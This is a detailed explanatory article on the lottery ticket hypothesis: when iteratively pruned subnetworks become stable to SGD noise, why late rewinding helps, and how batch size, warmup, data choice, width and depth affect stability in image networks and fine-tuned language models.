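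LeNet is an exception among the controls. Its randomly pruned and reinitialized subnetworks do not match the full network's accuracy, yet the error between two copies rises only slightly. This is not very surprising, since the full LeNet is also stable from step 0 and recognizing handwritten digits is easy. LeNet is consistent with the rule but is a weak test of it, partly because the stability threshold is loose for a network this accurate. LeNet gets 1.7% of test images wrong, so an averaged network could make twice as many mistakes and still count as stable.

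### Subnetworks with later weights

If subnetworks rewound to step 0 fail because they are unstable, rewinding to a later step should make them stable at about the point where it makes them accurate. Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis with many values of *k* and found that the two changes nearly coincide.

| Network | Weights remaining | Subnetwork stable from | Share of training done | Full network stable from |
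|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | Step 500 | 0.8% | Step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | Step 1,000 | 1.6% | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | Epoch 5 | 5.5% | Epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | Epoch 6 | 3.5% | Epoch 28 |

All four subnetworks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the points in the third column. The subnetworks that were stable from step 0 were also stable from every later rewind point.

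Neither control became stable or accurate from any rewind point, again with the exception of LeNet's stability. Reinitialization discards the weights *W*ₖ, so a later rewind point cannot help that subnetwork. The randomly pruned subnetwork is more informative because it keeps values from *W*ₖ, and so benefits from the same early training as the IMP subnetwork. Its failure shows that a few hundred or thousand steps of training are not enough to make a sparse network trainable, and that the mask also has to suit the weights.

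For the CIFAR-10 networks, Frankle and colleagues ran IMP separately for each rewind point *k*, so changing *k* changed both the mask and the starting weights. On ImageNet they pruned in one shot, taking the mask from the trained full network before any rewinding, so *k* mainly affected the starting weights. Because stability and accuracy improved together in both setups, the improvement does not seem to depend on IMP finding a better mask at later rewind points.

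Training a sparse network with late rewinding takes a lot of compute. Although the subnetwork starts from an early state, IMP can choose its mask only after training has finished, and getting ResNet-20 down to 16.8% of its weights takes eight rounds. Frankle and colleagues nonetheless saw an opportunity to prune earlier. Most methods prune near the end of training, but if a small trainable subnetwork exists after 1% or 5% of training, a better method might be able to prune at that point.

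### The state of a subnetwork when it becomes stable

At the rewind points in the table, the networks are still well short of their final accuracy. Frankle and colleagues report that the full ResNet-20's test error falls from about 30% at step 500 to 8.3% at the end of training, and Inception-v3's falls from about 40% at epoch 6 to 22%. These figures are rough; for VGG-16 at step 1,000, they give an error of about 20% in one place and 35% in another.

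The weights are also still far from their final values. At step 1,000, the weights that VGG-16's mask keeps are about three times as far from their final values as from their initial ones. For ResNet-20, the ratio is about two at step 2,000, well after its subnetwork has become stable. The ImageNet subnetworks are roughly halfway between their initial and final weights.

Unlike in the full networks, the L2 distance between a subnetwork's two copies falls when the subnetwork becomes stable. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance is as large as for the two controls when the subnetwork is rewound to step 0. At later rewind points it drops along with the barrier, and it levels off where the subnetwork becomes stable. After that, the distance between copies is 25% of the distance the subnetwork travels in training for ResNet-20, 45% for VGG-16, 27% for ResNet-50 and 28% for Inception-v3. The copies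 still do not reach the same weights, but the change is visible in a measure that does not involve averaging the two networks.

Frankle and colleagues also tracked the barrier during training. When copies of the ResNet-20 subnetwork ended training without a barrier between them, they had none at any epoch, just like copies of the full network. VGG-16 behaved differently when rewound to step 1,000, the earliest rewind point from which its subnetwork is stable. A barrier rose sharply soon after the copies separated, then gradually disappeared by the end of training. With rewinding to step 500, the barrier rose and shrank in the same way but did not disappear. Frankle and colleagues suggest that step 1,000 is a transition between unstable and stable rewind points. At least in this case, noise did push the two runs apart early on, and the rest of training removed the barrier between them.

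### Training error

A pruned network could lose test accuracy because it fits the training images well but generalizes badly to new ones, or because it fails to fit the training images.

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the unstable subnetworks never reach 0% training error, while the stable subnetworks and the full networks do. The unstable subnetworks have enough weights to reach it, because a subnetwork with the same number of weights fits the training set perfectly when it starts from a later rewind point. SGD does not find such a solution from the earlier point. Training error on ResNet-50 also falls as the subnetwork becomes stable. Frankle and colleagues did not have the compute to measure training error for Inception-v3.

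The barriers are nearly the same on training and test images. For ResNet-50, the training and test barriers are closer to each other than they were for the full network.

### Which network has to be stable

Later papers sometimes describe this result as if it concerned the full network. For example, *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) states that lottery tickets can be found once SGD becomes stable to different batch orders, without specifying that the subnetwork must be stable.

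The difference is 13 epochs for ResNet-50 and 22 for Inception-v3. The mistake is easy to make from VGG-16 alone, where both become stable at step 1,000. Frankle and colleagues add a little to the confusion by writing that the subnetworks become stable sooner in all cases. Their VGG-16 figures support only the weaker phrase they use elsewhere, "at least as early".

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* correctly attributes high stability during training to the tickets themselves and contrasts them with the subnetworks that failing methods produce.

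### Other sparsities

The comparison so far used one sparsity per network, at the limit of what IMP can achieve. Frankle and colleagues repeated it for the standard versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at every level from 80% of weights remaining down to levels where IMP fails. They recorded the median rewind point at which subnetworks become stable (a barrier below 2 points) and the median rewind point at which they become matching (here, an accuracy drop of less than 0.2 points). They divided the sparsities into three ranges.

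| Range | ResNet-20, weights remaining | VGG-16, weights remaining |
|---|---|---|
| I: even randomly pruned subnetworks match | More than 80% | More than 16.8% |
| II: only IMP subnetworks match | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Part of range II where IMP subnetworks become stable and matching at about the same step | 51.2% to 13.4% | 6.9% to 1.5% |
| III: not even IMP subnetworks match, from any rewind point tested | Less than 13.4% | Less than 1.2% |

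Only the third row bears on stability. With 20% of the remaining weights pruned per round, it covers rounds three to nine for ResNet-20 and roughly rounds twelve to nineteen for VGG-16. Subnetworks therefore become stable and matching together at seven or eight consecutive sparsity levels in each network, which makes the pattern much harder to attribute to a lucky choice of sparsity. But the pattern does not hold across the whole range where IMP has an advantage. VGG-16 subnetworks that keep between 16.8% and 6.9% of the weights beat random ones but do not become stable and matching together.

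IMP also changes when a network becomes stable. As IMP removes more weights, the subnetwork at first becomes stable from earlier rewind points. The earliest such point then stops changing, and at very high sparsity it moves later again. Random pruning only moves it later, until no rewind point gives a stable subnetwork. So removing weights makes a network more robust to SGD noise only if they are the right weights, and only up to a limit.

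### Why the rule fails at low sparsity

Instability does not by itself lower accuracy. Trained from step 0, the full ResNet-20 reaches 91.7% accuracy, the level its subnetworks have to match, even though two of its runs end with a large barrier between them. The same is true of lightly pruned networks. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a network with 80% of its weights is still so overparameterized that many good solutions exist, so it can match the full network's accuracy without being stable.

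The same noise can be harmless in a large network and harmful in a small one, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network has two hidden units and must learn to reproduce a positive input. Each unit multiplies the input by its first weight and then by its second, and the network adds the two results. If a unit's first weight is negative, the unit outputs zero and receives no updates, so it stays that way. (Real networks often use units of this kind, called rectified linear units.) Both units start with weights just above zero, so noise can easily make a first weight negative.

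Suppose noise switches off the second unit in one run and the first unit in another. In each run, the remaining unit learns the task with both its weights equal to 1, while the other unit's weights stay near zero, so both networks give the correct output. Averaging the two networks sets all the weights to about 0.5, so an input of 1 produces about 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The correct output is 1, so the averaged network has a squared-error loss of about 0.25. The full network is therefore unstable, even though it reaches full accuracy in each run.

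If one unit is pruned before training and noise switches off the other, the network outputs zero permanently and its loss stays at 1. A run that avoids this reaches a loss of 0. The barrier between a failed run and a successful one is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Rewinding to a state in which the first weight is already well above zero prevents both the failure and the barrier, because noise can no longer switch the unit off.

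In this example, runs either succeed perfectly or fail completely, whereas the accuracies of real subnetworks in the step-0 table vary by less than 0.2 points between initializations. A large sparse network could still behave similarly if each run lost a different small part of what it needed, which would lower accuracy by about the same amount in every run. The 2020 experiments do not show that this happens, but they fit the more general idea that when a network has few weights to spare, its accuracy depends heavily on which solution training reaches.

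### "Only when stable" and "whenever stable"

Frankle and colleagues state in their abstract that subnetworks reach full accuracy only when they are stable, meaning that no unstable subnetwork matches the full network. They come close to a separate claim, that every stable subnetwork matches, when they sum up the rewinding results by saying that IMP subnetworks at these extreme sparsities match when they are stable. Paul and colleagues restate the finding as "if and only if", which combines both claims.

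The second claim can't be true in general. If a subnetwork is rewound only to the last step of training, its copies have no training left in which to diverge. They are identical, so the barrier between them is zero, but without retraining after pruning, their accuracy is normally poor at high sparsity.

The 2020 results also contain less extreme exceptions. The low-rate subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are stable from every rewind point, but those rewound to the latest points no longer match the full network's accuracy, probably because too little training remains to recover from the pruning. In range III, subnetworks become more accurate when they become stable but never reach the full network's accuracy. The LeNet controls are stable or nearly so and fall 0.8 to 1.6 points short of it. *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* (2025) later described subnetworks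 that are stable from step 0 but train less well than those from IMP.

In the 2020 data, stability appears to be necessary for a very sparse subnetwork to reach full accuracy, but it does not reliably guarantee it. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign. This finding applies to subnetworks produced by IMP, at sparsities well beyond the point where random pruning fails.

### How strong the evidence is

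Even if stability is necessary for full accuracy, it may not be the cause. Frankle and colleagues never changed a subnetwork's stability while holding everything else fixed. Moving the rewind point also changes the starting weights, and warmup changes the whole early part of training. Either change might improve the subnetwork in some other way that makes it both more stable and more accurate. The randomly pruned controls show that some early training doesn't improve both stability and accuracy in every network, but they don't show what a good mask and a good rewind point have in common. A more direct test would keep the mask and starting weights fixed and reduce the SGD noise, for example by using larger batches.

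Whether stability and matching start at exactly the same step also depends on two thresholds. As with the full networks, a stricter limit on the barrier would move the start of stability later, and a looser accuracy threshold would move the start of matching earlier. The experiments also covered only some rewind points. The result is therefore only precise enough to show that stability and matching start at about the same step. The large differences between the IMP subnetworks and the controls do not depend on these choices.

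The evidence also covers a narrow range of networks. All of them classify images, and only two, both trained on CIFAR-10, have results across the full range of sparsities. The ImageNet evidence comes from a single sparsity, with one-shot pruning. A later result on ResNet-32 is consistent with the finding. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) compared IMP subnetworks with others adapted from tickets found in shallower networks. The IMP subnetworks were stable. Accuracy dropped by up to 8.72% between copies of the subnetworks adapted from ResNet-20, and by up to 69.72% between copies of those adapted from ResNet-14. The subnetworks with the larger drop were also less accurate. Stability and accuracy therefore varied together by degrees even though the rewind point did not change, but adapting a ticket from a shallower network could easily harm both.

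For ImageNet, Paul and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 over repeated rounds instead of in one shot, and reduced its number of weights about tenfold with no loss of test accuracy. This worked when they rewound to step 5,000 of 15,970, but not to step 0 or step 1,250, so late rewinding is still necessary when IMP gradually prunes ResNet-50 to well below 30% of its weights. However, they measured error barriers between subnetworks from successive pruning rounds, not between two runs of the same subnetwork, so their results do not establish at which step such a sparse ResNet-50 becomes stable to SGD noise.

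## Why training is unstable at first, and which networks need later rewinding

SGD noise acts on a network throughout training, but the outcome depends mostly on the noise near the start. How long this early period lasts depends on the state of the network, the strength of the noise and the training recipe. The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a network needs late rewinding, although the usual advice is that larger networks do.

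### The first few epochs

Whether a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks depends on the curvature of the loss. If two copies of a network differ slightly in one direction, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) in that direction. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5, the factor is 0.5, so the copies move closer together. With λ = 30, the factor is −2, so both copies overshoot the bottom of the valley and the distance between them doubles. Negative curvature, as on the top of a ridge, also separates them. In the earlier example with two weights, λ is −2 at the origin in the direction where both weights grow, which gives a factor of 1.2. If the curvature stayed the same, a difference of 0.01 would grow to almost 1 in 25 steps.

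*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) summarizes earlier measurements showing that the loss of real networks has strong positive and negative curvature around the random starting weights. Very soon after training starts, most directions become nearly flat, the negative curvature almost disappears, and a few directions with strong positive curvature stand out. ImageNet models, however, keep a good deal of negative curvature.

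They also tracked ResNet-20 through its first 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10. In the first ten steps or so, the gradients are very large, and the weights move fast and often change sign. The gradients then shrink until about step 200 and settle at a steady level by step 500. Accuracy reaches 55% by step 400, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. After that, the network keeps changing in the same ways but more and more slowly. Late rewinding starts to work over the same period, and rewinding to a point after step 2,000 brings essentially no further benefit.

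In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied how the functions a network can easily reach change during training. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. The kernel for inputs *x* and *x*′ is *J*(*x*)*J*(*x*′)ᵀ, where *J*(*x*) contains the derivatives of the outputs for *x* with respect to all the weights. If the kernel stayed fixed, training would be as simple as fitting a linear model. In ResNet-20, the kernel changed rapidly at first, then at a slower, steady pace. The slowdown came after two or three epochs, and copies of the network separated at that point had no error barrier between them. The same pattern appeared at a constant learning rate, so scheduled drops in the rate did not cause it.

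The early changes to the kernel are useful. Fort and colleagues trained networks normally up to a chosen epoch and then froze the kernel for the rest of training. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error from freezing it at the start. Freezing it after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs did about as well as normal training. They also compared frozen-kernel training with normal training at a very low learning rate. Normal training was better only if the comparison began in the first few epochs, before the barrier disappeared. Early training is therefore unusual even with tiny steps, so large steps through sharply curved regions can't be the whole explanation.

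Fort and colleagues found that copies made the same predictions more often the later they separated, and that two copies with no barrier between them were more alike than two copies with one. In the 2020 stability experiments, however, copies of a full network disagreed on about as many images whether or not they were stable. The reason for the difference is unclear. In both sets of experiments, stable copies still disagreed on many images.

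All these quantities change together within a few epochs, so we can't tell from their timing which one makes training stable. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of a network with identical SGD noise and exactly reproducible arithmetic, changing one copy's weights once. Without that change, the copies would have finished training with identical weights. In some runs the change was in a random direction, and in others it followed the gradient from an extra batch of images, which imitates one step of SGD noise.

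Kwok and colleagues mainly tested a version of ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights produced a large barrier. They then applied changes of this size to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight still produced a barrier. That change was well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces between runs.

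This sensitivity fell sharply within the first 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps. The learning rate was still rising, because warmup took up the first 2% of the run. The network became more stable while its steps were getting larger, which suggests that its own state had changed. Its response to different kinds of change supports this, since random changes and changes along a gradient both produced high barriers at the start, but later in training the network withstood random changes better than changes along a gradient.

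The distance between the copies and the barrier between them both grew more slowly than exponentially, and in nearly the same way regardless of the size of the initial change. The simple formula with 1 − ηλ predicts instead that the copies separate exponentially and that a larger initial change leaves them further apart. Curvature may explain how the copies begin to separate, but it does not explain how far apart they end up. Permutation alignment did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably differ in more than the order of their hidden units, though a better alignment method might still find a match.

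Kwok and colleagues found that ten times as much warmup made the network more stable, as did a wider, shallower design with a similar number of weights. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but changes made at the start of training still produced barriers. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than SGD.

Their results for batch size and weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) are harder to interpret. In the main text, they report that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, but in the appendix they report the opposite for both. Altıntaş and colleagues had found no significant effect from either in their smaller networks, although Kwok and colleagues cite that work as evidence that large batches increase stability.

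Kwok and colleagues tested only unpruned networks, so their results do not show whether changing a single weight would also separate two runs of an IMP subnetwork. The nearest evidence is from Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, who added random noise to the starting weights of ResNet-20 subnetworks and measured their final accuracy. Subnetworks rewound to step 500 lost their advantage over those rewound to step 0 once the noise reached between half and all of the spread of the initial weights. Those rewound to step 2,000 withstood noise equal to the full spread surprisingly well. This suggests that pruned networks also become more robust as the rewind point moves later. But a subnetwork can keep its accuracy while reaching a different solution, so the experiment does not show whether the noise would separate two runs.

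### Larger batches

Weaker gradient noise should also improve stability. Averaging the gradient over *B* examples makes the variance of its noise proportional to 1/*B*. With learning rate η, each step adds noise with variance proportional to η²/*B*, and covering a given stretch of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total variance over that stretch is proportional to η/*B*. By this estimate, making the batch ten times larger reduces noise as much as making the learning rate ten times smaller.

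In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) tested the link between stability and pruning by increasing the batch size instead of moving the rewind point. They ran 25 rounds of IMP on ResNet-20, resetting the weights to step 0 each time. The IMP subnetworks were no better than randomly reinitialized ones at the usual batch size of 128, but were clearly better at 1,024 and 2,048. The transition came at about 512, where ten epochs of warmup also helped, though warmup made little difference at larger batch sizes.

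The barrier between two runs of the same subnetwork was low only at the batch sizes where IMP worked. Maene and colleagues also measured the angle between the trained weights from different pruning rounds, using only the weights that remained in both rounds. At a batch size of 128, they were almost at right angles, as the weights of unrelated networks would be. At 1,024 and 2,048, the angles were very small, especially at medium sparsities, where accuracy was also best.

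These results have two weaknesses. One is the standard of success. Beating random reinitialization is easier than matching the full network, and a full network trained with the same large batches is an easier target than a normally trained one if those batches lower its accuracy too. Maene and colleagues concede that their large-batch subnetworks are not competitive with late rewinding under the usual training recipe, which they attribute to changing the batch size without adjusting anything else. Their experiment therefore shows that the original weights become useful at step 0 when training is stable, but it does not show how to reach the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-20 from those weights.

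The other weakness is that training lasted 85 epochs at every batch size, so larger batches meant fewer steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives about 33,000 steps at a batch size of 128 but only about 2,100 at 2,048. Every round of IMP starts from the same weights, so if training hardly moves them, the results will be close together regardless of the noise.

Maene and colleagues noticed this effect in the reinitialized networks, whose angles also shrank slightly at large batch sizes, and attributed it to the smaller number of steps. The slight change suggests that the much smaller angles between IMP rounds need another explanation, unless each reinitialized network started from its own random weights. In that case, the networks would have stayed nearly at right angles to each other however little they moved, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of shorter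 training.

Lower learning rates also let IMP work from step 0, but they have the same problem. Cutting the rate tenfold reduces both η/*B* and the sum of the learning rates over the run tenfold, so the weights probably travel less. Warmup better separates these two effects. Raising the rate steadily from zero reduces the sum by at most half, yet it was enough to make VGG-16 subnetworks stable from step 0 at the same peak rate. Shorter travel is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason. Training at a batch size of 2,048 for 33,000 steps would settle the question for batch size.

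Maene and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 and kept the number of steps the same. The accuracy lost by pruning to 30% of the weights fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 points, while the full network's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 72.1%. They took the figures for the higher rate from the 2020 paper, which used a slightly different setup, so the 0.4-point difference in accuracy loss is weak evidence.

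They also argue that large enough batches can make any network stable, since a batch containing the whole training set leaves no sampling noise (apart from random augmentation). This is true in theory, but Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that even then, two runs of a full network from step 0 could separate because of rounding differences in the hardware.

### The number of weights

The number of weights does not explain well which networks need late rewinding, even though researchers first needed it when they moved from small networks to larger ones.

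| Network | Weights | Data | Does IMP work from step 0 on the usual recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | Handwritten digits | Yes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,000 | CIFAR-10 | No |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | CIFAR-10 | No |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | ImageNet | No |

LeNet and ResNet-20 are almost the same size. Conv-4 has nearly nine times as many weights as ResNet-20 but does not need late rewinding. VGG-16 has more than 50 times as many weights as ResNet-20, yet the full VGG-16 becomes stable in half as many steps. The ResNet-20 subnetwork becomes stable before the VGG-16 subnetwork, but the comparison is uneven because the VGG-16 subnetwork is much sparser.

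Whether a network needs later rewinding can also depend on how it is trained. Maene and colleagues kept Conv-4 at 2.4 million weights but made IMP fail on it by using small batches, strong weight decay and a schedule that kept the learning rate high for longer.

Altıntaş and colleagues tried to separate the other possible causes by starting with very simple networks and adding one feature at a time. They measured stability from step 0. Their simplest networks were linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. On handwritten digits, eight-layer linear networks trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01 had a barrier of only 0.06 percentage points, so depth alone did not cause instability with these settings. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the barrier was 0.07 points for four layers but about 74 for eight.

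The stability of linear networks under SGD fits a theoretical result by Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026). In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, they found that deep linear networks learn the components of a task in order of size, and that SGD noise affects how long each component takes to learn but not the order. The noise affecting a component is strongest before the network has fully learned it, then fades. Their exact results require simplifying assumptions about the weights, and they did not measure barriers, but they describe a case in which noise can be strong during learning without changing the outcome much.

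Depth mattered once Altıntaş and colleagues made the networks nonlinear, which they did by gradually reducing how much of a negative signal each hidden unit passed on. With several hidden layers, the barrier grew as the units became less linear. With one hidden layer, it stayed close to zero, even with ordinary rectified linear units. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) saw a similar difference in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* when they trained two copies of a network on separate halves of a dataset. Of their fully connected, VGG and ResNet models, only the fully connected networks with one hidden layer avoided barriers. Different data is a larger disturbance than a different order of the same data, but the result again suggests that depth makes networks more sensitive.

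Convolution provides further evidence against weight count as the cause. Altıntaş and colleagues compared a convolutional layer, which reuses its filters across the image, with a layer that also looks at small patches but has separate weights for each position, and therefore many more weights. The larger layer stayed connected, while the convolutional one developed a barrier. Sharing weights across positions therefore seems to reduce stability even though it makes the network smaller. A layer based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, also became less stable.

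When Altıntaş and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the barrier, adjusted for accuracy, also increased with the difficulty of the data. The optimizer and learning rate affected the barrier even with one hidden layer. On the digits, it was 0.05 points with SGD and 2.86 with Adam, each at its own high learning rate. Warmup over the first 5% of training reduced Adam's barrier to 0.23.

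Width appears to make training more stable. Of the single changes Kwok and colleagues made to the standard setup, switching to a wide, shallow network gave the most stability, although that network had about as many weights as the standard one. It differed in both width and depth, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Theory also gives a reason to expect width to matter, because in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and a low learning rate, the tangent kernel hardly changes and training is nearly linear. VGG-16 is much wider than ResNet-20 and slightly shallower, which may be why it becomes stable sooner despite its size.

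The two ImageNet networks combine a harder task with greater depth and more weights, so any of these could explain why they become stable late. The controlled experiments suggest that depth and task difficulty matter more than weight count. But those experiments used small, unpruned networks, so they can't predict an exact rewind point for ResNet-50.

### What the network needs to learn first

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos tested whether the early steps help only by moving the weights out of a sharply curved region, in which case what the network learns during them might not matter much. They replaced the early part of training with other tasks and then ran IMP from the resulting weights. Training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with random labels for up to ten epochs was no better than starting from step 0, and training for longer gave worse results.

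However, the network could also reach a good rewind point without the usual labels. This took 40 epochs of training to predict how far each image had been rotated, compared with about 1.25 epochs (500 steps) of normal training. Forty epochs on heavily blurred images with correct labels also worked. Combining rotation with blurring worked for VGG-13 but not for ResNet-20. The network seems to need some real structure from the images, and it learns that structure much faster with labels.

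The full network also has to do this early learning before pruning. Training a subnetwork on the rotation task after pruning gave no benefit over rewinding to step 0, and it lowered the accuracy of a subnetwork already rewound to step 500.

A network can reach a good rewind point by training on a small part of the dataset. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) restricted the images available before the rewind point and used the full dataset afterwards. The tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-56 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset of the same type. With all the data, good rewind points appeared at step 400 for CIFAR-10 and step 800 for the other two. At half those step counts, a small random sample produced a rewind point at least as good as the full dataset did. The samples ranged from 4.1% of the images for CIFAR-100 to 28.4% for CINIC-10,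 so the networks saw the same images several times.

Choosing easy images worked even better. Paul and colleagues scored each image by how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer early in training, averaged over several networks. Training on the easiest images produced a rewind point as good as the normal one in half as many steps, while training on the hardest images produced a poor one. When they replaced 10% or 50% of the labels with random ones, a random sample of images was no longer good enough, but the easiest images still worked. This saves little compute, because the scores require training several networks first and IMP still needs its many rounds.

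Earlier research had found that warmup works by moving the network to a region of lower maximum curvature before the learning rate peaks. Paul and colleagues found that warmup on the same easy images did not reduce curvature in this way, but warmup on a small set of medium-hard to hard images did. Easy images therefore produce a good rewind point sooner without flattening the loss as warmup does. This is the clearest sign that reaching a flatter region and reaching a good rewind point are separate, even though both happen early and both help IMP.

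Paul and colleagues also found a better predictor in the full network. They measured the barrier between two copies separately for each training image, and found that a rewind point worked better for IMP when more images had no barrier. This may help explain why rewinding can work before the full network is stable as a whole, because the copies may already be connected on many of the images by then. Like the 2020 results, this evidence is correlational.

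### Pretrained networks

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on a new task starts from weights already trained on a large dataset rather than random weights. To test whether more training always makes a network more stable, Kwok and colleagues changed the weights of one copy of a network during fine-tuning.

Small image classifiers behaved as expected. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had almost no barrier after changes of up to 1% of the scale of the initial weights. Fine-tuning from an early checkpoint was less stable. Transferring from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 gave larger barriers than the reverse.

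Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, a transformer, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The final checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, which test whether a text answers a question or follows from another text. They found the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a text-generating transformer with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. Its last checkpoint had trained on 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

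This is not simply a difference between language and images. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned two vision transformers, each with 86 million weights, on CIFAR-100. Both had already trained on a large version of ImageNet, and one had then trained further on the standard version. The one with the extra training had barriers about ten times higher.

They suggest that a model trained for a long time may fit its pretraining data too closely and become brittle. They note that the final BERT checkpoint scored worse on the two tasks before fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because all the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning without pruning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate despite its lower stability, scoring 91% on the question-answering task against 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

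In 2020, Chen and colleagues pruned BERT, a language model, and found subnetworks that trained well without rewinding to a later step of fine-tuning. Maene and colleagues suggest that Adam's low learning rates may have kept training stable. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which had already been trained for far longer than the weights at any rewind point in the image experiments.

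## What a mask tells the rewound network

IMP chooses its mask from the weights at the end of training but applies it to weights from near the beginning. A weight that ends up small may be large at the rewind point, and pruning the smallest weights at the rewind point instead gives a less accurate network. The mask therefore contains information from later in training. That information should help only if retraining leads to a solution similar to the one the mask came from, because a weight that one solution doesn't need may be essential in another. In the earlier example with two hidden units, a mask that removes the idle unit works only if the other unit learns the task again.

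### Relearning the pruned solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, proposed that a rewound subnetwork succeeds because it relearns the solution it was pruned from. They first checked whether larger gradients at the start of training could explain its success. Sparse networks with random starting weights often have very small gradients, so they learn slowly at first. The rewound subnetworks had equally small gradients at the start but still trained well.

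They then compared each retrained subnetwork with the pruned network that had supplied its mask. They did this for LeNet5, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with 5% of its weights remaining and reset to their starting values, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 20% remaining and rewound to about epoch 6. As a control, they trained networks with the same masks from new random weights.

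The retrained ResNet-50 subnetworks ended at an L2 distance of 39 from the pruned network, compared with 216 for the controls. For LeNet5, the subnetworks ended more than three times closer than the controls. In both cases, the straight line from the retrained subnetwork to the pruned network had no barrier, but the line from the control did.

Their predictions were similar too. The table gives results for five ResNet-50 networks of each kind. An ensemble combines the predictions of all five, which helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

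| Sparse ResNet-50 | Mean accuracy | Images classified differently from the pruned network | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mask, rewound weights | 75.73% | 9.4% | 76.27% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.16% | 20.3% | 74.05% |
| Separately trained and pruned networks | 75.65% | 16.2% | 77.80% |

The controls make more mistakes, so they would disagree with the pruned network more often anyway. The last row is a fairer comparison because those networks are about as accurate as the rewound ones. The rewound subnetworks disagreed with each other on 8.9% of images, almost the same rate at which they disagreed with the pruned network, so by this measure the pruned network looks like another run of the same subnetwork.

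A shared starting point does not explain the similarity. When Evci and colleagues trained LeNet5 several times from one set of random weights under the same mask, the runs disagreed on 3.2% of images, compared with 0.4% for the rewound subnetworks. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in ResNet-20 with 10% of its weights remaining. Five retrained copies of one subnetwork disagreed on 3.5% of images, while five separately pruned networks disagreed on 9.3%.

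Evci and colleagues tested only one sparsity per network and made their masks by gradual pruning within a single run instead of by IMP. Their pruned ResNet-50 was about a percentage point less accurate than the full network, so the solution its subnetworks relearned was not quite matching. They expected the effect to be stronger with IMP.

A more basic objection is that similarity may not cause the success. If training is very stable, runs from the same starting point will end close together whether or not being close improves their accuracy. Maene and colleagues raised this possibility and designed an experiment to test it.

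### Pushing training away from earlier solutions

Maene and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity to the solutions from earlier pruning rounds. If *W*₁ to *W*ₙ are those solutions, *W* is the current set of weights and *m* is the current mask, the penalty is

*J*(*W*) = (λ/*n*) Σᵢ cos²(*m* ⊙ *W*, *m* ⊙ *W*ᵢ)

Here, cos is the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Maene and colleagues set λ to 2. With one earlier solution and a cosine of 0.9, the penalty is 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. This is large compared with the usual classification loss, which is about 2.3 for guessing evenly among ten classes. Once the weights are at right angles to all the earlier solutions, the penalty is zero and no longer affects training.

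They applied it to ResNet-20 with large batches, a setting in which IMP works from step 0. The penalty lowered the accuracy of IMP subnetworks to about that of randomly reinitialized ones, but it did not hurt the reinitialized subnetworks. The results were similar on LeNet and Conv-4, although IMP kept a very slight advantage on Conv-4, probably because the penalty was a little too weak to separate the solutions fully.

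The penalty has to cover all the earlier solutions. When Maene and colleagues repelled LeNet only from its most recent solution, it returned to the one before that, so the solutions alternated from round to round. It still found winning tickets, but they were less accurate than normal.

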